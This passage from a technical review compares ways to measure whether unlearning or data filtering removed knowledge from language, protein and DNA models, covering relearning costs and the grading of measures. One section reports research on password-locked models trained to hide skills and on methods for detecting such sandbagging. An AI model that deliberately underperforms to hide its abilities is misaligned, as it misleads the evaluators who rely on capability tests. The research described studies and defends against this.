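Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text that was half biology and counted how many biology tokens each needed to match the unfiltered model's biology loss. One of the models had learned biology normally and then been put through RMU unlearning.

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
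| Gradient masking | 92 million |

The full training set contains about 137 million biology tokens. The RMU model needed roughly a tenth of that to recover, which is hard to explain unless it still had most of its biology knowledge. The other three models needed about two thirds, so they were learning much of the subject from scratch.

A single loss can't reveal this difference. Suppose three models all start with a loss on biology 1 nat above that of the unfiltered model. The first has all the knowledge but suppresses it, the second never learned it, and for the third, half of the rise comes from each cause. With invented numbers, the remaining gap might shrink like this:

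| Biology tokens | Suppressed | Never learned | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 million | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 40 million | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 90 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two models finish at the same time, so the shape of the curve can matter as well as its end point. A steep early drop suggests that part of the knowledge was only suppressed.

Gradient masking produced a mild version of the mixed pattern. The masked model was slightly worse at general text, so the researchers also compared it with filtered models stopped early, at about the same general loss. During recovery, its biology loss at first fell faster than that of the model from the weakest filter, then followed the same course. The researchers take this as a sign that masking erased some of the biology more superficially. Although the masked model had the highest biology loss, it was no harder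 to restore than the weakly filtered model when their general loss was about the same.

This test counts a capability as recovered once the model reaches a target loss, so part of the improvement may come from learning the style of the text. Checking whether the model has recovered the facts requires asking it questions about them.

### Filtered models that answer questions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models large enough to answer questions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, and the models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

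The researchers found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right in the biology part of WMDP, the obvious test to use. They therefore made two harder versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that none of three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side. The evaluator computes the perplexity of each answer separately, corrects for length, and counts the most likely answer as the model's choice.

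The second version is still a likelihood test, like the usual way of scoring WMDP. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on this version.

Which safeguard looked best depended on the version of the test. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to divert its internal activations on harmful text, gave slightly lower scores than filtering when the model saw all the options and slightly higher scores when it didn't.

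The two methods differed much more clearly after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of biology papers, in about 10,000 steps. By their account, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training. They repeated the procedure with Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't improve.

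The Wikipedia run is the better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because training on text without any biology can undo suppression but can't teach the model the answers to questions about viruses.

The filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge but could still use it when someone else supplied it. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking interfered with this ability, and combining it with filtering was more robust than either method alone. No model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

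Task scores also have weaknesses, as a failed experiment in the same paper shows. O'Brien and colleagues wrote versions of biology documents with deliberately wrong content and trained models on them, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the models had become more familiar with biological concepts and could exploit hints in the questions.

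### Protein models

Developers also filter the training data of protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in the chains that make up proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one model on all the data and others without viral proteins, so every filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart of the same size.

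The loss was measured by hiding one amino acid at a time and checking how much probability the model gave to the right one. Each prediction can use the amino acids on both sides, so multiplying these probabilities doesn't give the likelihood of the whole chain. The average loss can still be used like a per-token loss to compare two models on the same proteins.

They also tested how well the model predicts the effects of mutations, which is closer to a useful ability. Laboratories have measured how well many mutated proteins function. The model ranks the same mutations by the probability it assigns to the new amino acid relative to the original one, and the score is the rank correlation between this ranking and the laboratory results. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table shows how removing all viral proteins changed the two measures.

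| Model size | Rise in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in mutation score | p-value for the mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.84 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.82 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.26 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.003 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.0003 |

Loss rises by a statistically significant amount at every model size, even at 8 million parameters, where the rise is far too small to matter. The mutation score falls significantly only in the two largest models. A developer who reported only the loss of the 35-million-parameter model could truthfully say that filtering had made it worse at viral proteins, even though its ability to rank mutations hadn't measurably changed.

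Part of the explanation is that the loss comes from 5,161 proteins and the mutation score from only 31 sets of laboratory measurements, so the mutation score could easily miss a real decline at 150 million parameters. A third measure supports this reading. It tests whether the models' internal activations reveal which distant parts of a protein touch each other, using 1,403 viral protein chains. Filtering already caused a significant decline of 1.6 percentage points on this measure at 150 million parameters.

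The models at the two smallest sizes probably had little ability on viral proteins to lose, so filtering mainly kept the larger models from acquiring it. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the mutation score on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, both groups gained about 0.23.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also stopped after 150,000 training steps, whereas the original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000. The gap in loss was still growing then, so longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering.

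### One family of viruses behind the average

The 0.173-nat rise in the largest model's loss on viral proteins averages over very different proteins. Among families with at least 20 test proteins, retroviruses alone account for about 77.5% of the rise, though they make up only 926 of the 5,161 test proteins. Their loss must therefore have risen by roughly 0.75 nats, and the loss on all other viral proteins by only about 0.05.

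Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, with a loss of 1.05 nats at 3 billion parameters, compared with 1.64 for the next best family. Across families, filtering tended to worsen predictions most where the unfiltered model had been strongest. This makes sense, since a model can't get much worse at predicting proteins that it already predicts badly.

The average can therefore be a poor guide to the viruses that most worry a developer. At 650 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.361 nats on the group of test proteins that contains most of the retroviruses, but by only 0.070 on proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity control lists. The mutation scores were similarly uneven. In the largest model, the researchers could be confident of a decline in only one family, the retroviruses.

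In the models with 650 million parameters, a broader filter removed 42 times as many proteins but raised average loss only about 1.6 times as much. When only some viral families were removed, most of the damage was limited to those families. A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a particular family should therefore measure loss on that family, not on viruses in general.

### The price of recovery

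To measure recovery, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins. They recorded the compute, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ calculations), needed for each measure to become at least as good as the matching unfiltered model's. They tested the models only at intervals, so each compute figure is a range.

For the largest model, the mutation score recovered after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs and the loss after 14 to 24. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a filtered model could match its unfiltered counterpart at predicting mutations while its loss was still clearly higher. A developer who checked only the loss would then think the safeguard was still working.

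Both figures come from the same filtered model, but they cover different viruses. The loss is measured on proteins from viruses that infect bacteria and from viruses without a known family, whereas the mutation score averages 45 sets of measurements from 11 viral families. The choice of viruses greatly affects how much compute the loss takes to recover. In the model with 650 million parameters, the loss on the bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to recover, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for the mutation score. But the loss on the group with most of the retroviruses had recovered by the first check, at no more than 0.6 exaFLOPs, and the loss on the pathogens from the control lists took 1.2 to 1.7.

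The results show that a model can have raised loss on some viral proteins while its ability on others has been restored, but not that loss recovers more slowly than ability on the same proteins. For the retrovirus group at 650 million parameters, loss recovered at least as fast as ability. The mutation score is an average, and at the end of fine-tuning the scores on some sets of measurements were still below the unfiltered model's level, by as much as 0.136.

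The researchers estimate that the more expensive of the two recoveries would cost $47 to $79 in rented computing time. At the same rates, restoring the mutation score would cost about $16 to $23. The model's original training took more than 200 times as much compute as the more expensive recovery.

The filtered model was never trained on a viral protein that the filter recognised, so by the strictest definition the capability was gone. Recovering it still cost only $79, which is roughly the cost of teaching the subject to a model already trained on other proteins. For an unlearned model, by contrast, such a low cost would suggest that the knowledge had been there all along.

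Comparing a model's recovery cost with the cost for a model that never learned the subject can therefore show whether the knowledge was removed or merely suppressed. To judge how much protection the removal gives, the recovery cost has to be compared with what an attacker can afford. Maiwald and colleagues put a single fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance* at about $50, so those models' resistance to 10,000 steps is not a serious financial obstacle either. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't a large amount of fine-tuning, and expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but most of the relevant protein data is public.

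Larger filtered models needed more fine-tuning to recover the capability. They improved more with each step, but they had a larger gap to close because unfiltered models of the same size were so much better. If the trend continued, much larger models could need a great deal of fine-tuning to recover, although nobody has tested this beyond 3 billion parameters.

Even fine-tuning without any viral data restored some ability, though how much depends on the comparison. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before any such training. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091, or by about a fifth, when both were trained. The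 63% figure is relevant to a developer who wants to know how capable an attacker could make the model, but the smaller figure is better evidence of how much filtering still limits the model.

### Genome models without an unfiltered twin

Evo 2 is an open model of DNA. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and people). They then tested its perplexity on such viruses and its ability to predict mutations. Both kinds of evidence are weaker than in the protein experiments because no version of Evo 2 was trained on the full data.

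Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version more thoroughly. Their framework, BioRiskEval, measures the model's perplexity on viral genomes and how well it predicts the effects of mutations and how deadly a virus strain is in mice. They ran these tests before and after fine-tuning, and trained linear probes on the model's internal activations.

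Evo 2 was fine-tuned on viruses from one genus, a group of closely related species, with one species held back. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one high-end chip, its perplexity on the held-back species was about as low as on harmless bacterial DNA it had seen in training. When a whole genus was held back from its family, perplexity on that genus fell by only about 20% after 1,000 steps in one case and did not fall significantly after 2,000 in another. Some genomes are easier to predict than others, so matching the perplexity on harmless DNA doesn't prove that the model has fully learned these viruses.

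Evo 2's own likelihoods were at first almost useless for predicting the effects of mutations, with an average rank correlation of 0.034. After about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one chip, the correlation was 0.164, similar to that of an ESM-2 model trained on unfiltered data. A probe on Evo 2 without fine-tuning reached 0.159. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model had encoded this knowledge despite the filter.

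Their own control makes that conclusion less certain. They trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not designed for DNA, and Evo 2's score was 52.8% higher, so the Llama probe reached about 0.10, nearly two thirds of Evo 2's score. The probes learned from 400 measured mutations in each set and then predicted others from the same sets, so much of their success may come from those examples. This also gives the probe an advantage over ESM-2, whose predictions were made without training on such examples. The gap between the Evo 2 and Llama probes is better evidence that Evo 2 had learned something relevant, though it could have learned it from general patterns in DNA.

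The test of predicting how deadly virus strains are gives a clearer reason to distrust perplexity. Fine-tuning on related viruses lowered perplexity substantially within 100 steps, but improved the best probe result by only about 5%. Before fine-tuning, the model had already reached a correlation of 0.46, compared with about 0.26 for Llama. Wei and colleagues write that perplexity "may not be a suitable proxy" for this kind of knowledge. The evidence covers only one type of virus, and each probe had just 37 training examples.

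A low perplexity can also make a model look more capable than it is. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 DNA and RNA models on viral sequences, and had the generative models write sequences too. It reports loss in bits per base, where guessing evenly among the four bases gives a loss of exactly 2 bits. The largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, was the best overall, but its median loss on viruses of humans and other primates was about 1.82 bits. That is only slightly better than guessing, which may reflect the filter or how hard DNA is to predict.

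The researchers tested whether the models could write working genes by giving them the start of a viral gene to complete. They then checked whether the result could be translated into a protein without an early stop signal. Some models with acceptable losses wrote sequences whose short patterns were very different from those of real genes. Evo 1.5 matched the real patterns more closely than the earlier Evo 1, but its genes passed the check about a quarter less often when short and a third less often at medium length.

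A model can have a good loss and still generate bad genes. Cells read a gene in groups of three bases, and one misplaced stop signal cuts the protein short. Suppose a model is perfect except that it puts 1% of its probability on a wrong stop signal at each group. This adds only about 0.005 bits per base to its loss, but in a gene with 300 groups, only about 5% of its outputs would avoid every false stop (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). When the loss is computed, the model predicts each base from the correct preceding sequence, so one mistake can't spoil what follows.

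Ye and colleagues also used AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to compare 1,143 generated genes with their natural counterparts. Only 22 pairs had broadly similar shapes, and the best matches were mostly short proteins, often from viruses that infect bacteria. They see the gap between likelihood and function as a possible biosecurity risk. Their results seem to point more towards the opposite error, where a developer sees low loss on viral DNA and assumes the model can design working proteins.

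## Testing the measures on models whose knowledge is known

A likelihood score is misleading when it suggests that a model has forgotten something that an attack then brings back. It's hard to tell how often this happens, because nobody knows exactly what an unlearned model has kept. Researchers can instead test a measure on models whose knowledge is clear from their training, some that learned the facts and others that never saw them.

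### Three models against three

The evaluator computes one score per model and checks whether the models that have the knowledge score higher. Suppose the score is the average probability of the reference answers. Three models that learned the facts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three that never saw them score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. These numbers are invented. There are nine ways to pair a model from one pool with a model from the other, and the model with the knowledge scores higher in eight of them. The exception is 0.3 against 0.4. The AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, here 8/9 or 0.89:

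$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{a\in P}\sum_{b\in N}\mathbf{1}[m(a)>m(b)]$$

$P$ is the pool of models with the knowledge, $N$ is the pool without it, and $m$ is the score. The name stands for the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of $P$ that scores above each possible threshold against the share of $N$ that does.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would leave it at 0.89. A measure can have a high AUROC even if ignorant models score far above zero, as the retrained model did when Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled it 128 times per question. But an evaluator judging a single unlearned model needs a threshold, and no threshold classifies all six models correctly. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies the model at 0.3 as ignorant, and one of 0.25 misclassifies the model at 0.4 as knowledgeable.

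### Sixty small models

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) graded 12 measures this way in *OpenUnlearning*. They fine-tuned 60 copies of Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors. Half the copies learned the facts about 20 of these authors, covered by 400 questions, and the other half did not.

A measure might separate the pools by detecting the format of the training text instead of the facts, so the researchers varied the format. The pool with the knowledge had ten models trained on the original answers, ten on paraphrased answers, and ten on biographies containing the same facts. The other pool had ten models trained on no text about the 20 authors, ten on wrong answers to the same questions, and ten on biographies of celebrities. For each group of ten, the researchers trained at five learning rates and saved a copy after five and after ten passes through the data.

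None of these 60 models had gone through unlearning. To find out how the measures perform on unlearned models, Dorna and colleagues used about 400 more, made with eight methods. They couldn't know what each of these had kept, so they tested them indirectly. For each measure, they took the models that it rated as having forgotten and that still had at least 80% of their general usefulness. They then trained these models on the forgotten facts for one pass and compared the rise in the score with the rise for a retrained model:

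$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{rise for the retrained model}}{\text{rise for the unlearned model}},\,1\right)$$

If the score rises by 0.2 for the retrained model and 0.5 for the unlearned one, $R$ is 0.4. The unlearned model probably still had some of the knowledge, and the measure had missed it.

They also quantized models, which means storing the weights with less precision, here 4 bits each. Quantization adds no information about the authors, so it shouldn't raise the score. The grade is the score before quantization divided by the score after, again capped at 1. The table shows the results for seven of the measures. The overall grade is a harmonic mean, which is low if any of its components is low.

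| Measure | AUROC | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
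| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks as most likely when given the correct tokens before them. Extraction strength is based on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. It came first overall, as it had in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

The plain probability of the reference answer put 18% of the pairs in the wrong order. Two other likelihood-based measures did much better. The truth ratio compares right answers with wrong ones, and the membership test compares the loss on the forget set with the loss on similar questions that no model has seen. Plain probability depends on how well a model has learned the style of the answers as well as the facts, and both comparisons probably cancel some of the effect of style. The ten models trained on wrong answers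 may also have made the task easier for the truth ratio.

Small differences in AUROC mean little here. The standard error would be roughly 0.03 to 0.07 if the 30 models in each pool were independent, but they are not fully independent because they share training data.

The truth ratio had the highest AUROC, but models that had forgotten the facts by this measure often relearned them much faster than the retrained model did. The probability of a paraphrase had the best relearning grade but the worst AUROC. Stability alone does not make a measure useful. As Dorna and colleagues point out, a measure that always gave the same number would be perfectly stable.

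Raw probability got only 0.60 for quantization. The formula may partly explain this, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 halves the grade even though both values are tiny.

### How much depends on the formula

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the grading with 20 measures and 150 unlearned models. They objected that the original formulas penalise only rises. Quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers its word overlap with the reference answer whatever it knows, and the measure then gets full marks for stability. Their formula for quantization penalises changes in both directions:

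$$Q=1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|}$$

Here $m$ is the score before quantization and $m'$ the score after. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 gets a grade of 0.67, whereas the original formula would give it 1. The relearning formula was changed in the same way.

The AUROCs hardly changed, staying at 0.95 for the truth ratio and 0.82 for raw probability and falling from 0.92 to 0.89 for extraction strength. The stability grades changed a lot. Raw probability's grade on quantization rose from 0.60 to 0.92, while the truth ratio's grade on relearning fell from 0.43 to 0.23 and its overall rank fell from third of 12 measures to 16th of 20. The different set of unlearned models may account for some of this.

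The unlearning depth score, the researchers' own measure, received the highest grade. To compute it, they copy the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original model and measure how much this lowers the log-probability of the tokens that state the fact. They divide that drop by the drop caused by a retrained model's activations. If the retrained model's activations lower the log-probability by 2 nats and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the fact counts as 25% erased at that layer. The final score is a weighted average over the layers where the retrained model's activations make a noticeable difference.

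The score had an AUROC of 0.971. It is still based on likelihood, but it leaves out the words that don't express the fact and compares the unlearned model with both the original and a retrained one. It can therefore be used only where a retrained model exists.

The choice of measures can also decide which unlearning method looks best. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU. GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain term) came first when they combined measures of forgetting and usefulness, but last when they added membership tests, which penalise a model for differing from the retrained one in either direction.

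### Skills behind a password

In *OpenUnlearning*, all 30 models with the knowledge had learned the facts openly, so an AUROC of 0.92 doesn't show that a measure can detect knowledge a model has but doesn't display. In the three-against-three example, suppose the model that scored 0.6 learns to refuse and its score drops to 0.05. It still has the knowledge, but the AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.56 (5/9).

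Researchers can build models that are known to hide a skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. One of these models, based on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, wrote good programs when given the password and otherwise imitated the poor programs written by Pythia-1B.

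Without the password, a password-locked model gives high probability to the weaker model's mistakes that it was trained to imitate, so it gives a correct program a low probability. Suppose the loss on a correct 200-token program is 0.3 nats per token with the password and 0.8 without it. The total loss differs by 100 nats, but the same weights produce both losses, so none of the difference can be due to lost skill. Greenblatt and colleagues measured how many answers were correct, not the loss.

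Fine-tuning usually unlocked the skill without the password. In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one locked subject generally unlocked the others, even if each subject had its own password, but demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock them.

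Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers. It recovered most of the skill at programming and at explaining errors in code if the locked model's answers were good enough to start from. It did worse at mathematics, where the model imitating Pythia-1B rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team hid skills in models and another tried to identify those models. Models that imitated a weaker model's probabilities, and not just its chosen answers, were harder to detect. An evaluator who measured such a model's likelihoods would presumably see those of the weaker model. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every model with a hidden skill. It sometimes also raised the scores of models without one, so a higher score didn't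 prove that a skill had been hidden. Feng and colleagues' warning that an attack can supply the knowledge it seems to recover also applies here.

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues built further models of this kind for *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 comparison of elicitation methods. Some use an ordinary password lock, and others use circuit breaking. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tested several methods on four of these models, all versions of Mistral, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The table gives accuracy after each method. It shows which methods recovered more of the hidden skill, but not what share they recovered.

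| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
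| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The last row is the researchers' own method, which trains small corrections to the attention heads whose links to related heads weaken most when a model hides its skill.

Fine-tuning almost always did at least as well as prompts on Che and colleagues' unlearned models. But on both password-locked models here, five examples in the prompt worked better than either standard kind of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results also varied widely from run to run, so a single failed run would have been weak evidence that the skill was absent. On the circuit-broken base model, the same five examples did much worse than fine-tuning. An evaluator who doesn't know how a skill might be hidden therefore needs to try both prompts and fine-tuning.

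Real hidden skills may be harder to recover than password-locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock can be a simple rule, and that they specifically trained their models to be good at the hidden tasks. In a toy experiment, unlocking very small models took two to four times as much data when the models had learned the lock from the start of training rather than through later fine-tuning.

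### Do the grades carry over to other models?

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) graded measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The table compares their AUROCs with those from the two gradings on TOFU.

| Measure | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
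| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The order of the truth ratio and raw probability reversed. A statistical comparison with the retrained model's truth ratios had the best AUROC, 0.991, while BLEU, another measure of word overlap, had the best overall grade. The grades seem to repeat well on the same benchmark with the same small model, but they don't carry over reliably to another setup. Coming first on TOFU is therefore not enough reason to choose a measure for a large language model.

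All three gradings also used facts that the models had learned by fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025) had already criticised TOFU, MUSE and MLLMU-Bench (the benchmark of invented people that Chen and colleagues used) for testing only this kind of knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* lists eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle images, six of which rely on fine-tuned knowledge.

The same paper compared the two kinds of knowledge directly. It paired real faces and landmarks, which the models had learned in their original training, with invented people and landmarks, which they learned by fine-tuning. It then used NPO with identical settings to unlearn each set. In both models tested, performance on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the original knowledge declined much more slowly.

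This shows that the methods work less well on knowledge from original training. It doesn't show that the measures do, but there is reason to expect raw likelihood to work less well there too. The models in *OpenUnlearning* were trained on the same few hundred facts five or ten times, mostly as short answers. A fact from original training may appear in hundreds of different wordings, so a model can have learned it well and still give any one reference answer a modest probability.

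How a model learned a fact also affects how well unlearning works. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that unlearning was more effective when models had learned from paraphrased descriptions, and that removing a single fact from a longer passage was difficult.

Evaluating the measures on knowledge from original training would require training two pools of models from scratch, which is expensive. The closest substitute is probably O'Brien and colleagues' set of models, which includes unfiltered models, in which the knowledge is present, filtered models, in which it is absent, and circuit-broken models, in which it is hidden. The set is too small to estimate AUROC precisely, but before fine-tuning, the biology tests barely separated the filtered models from the circuit-broken ones.
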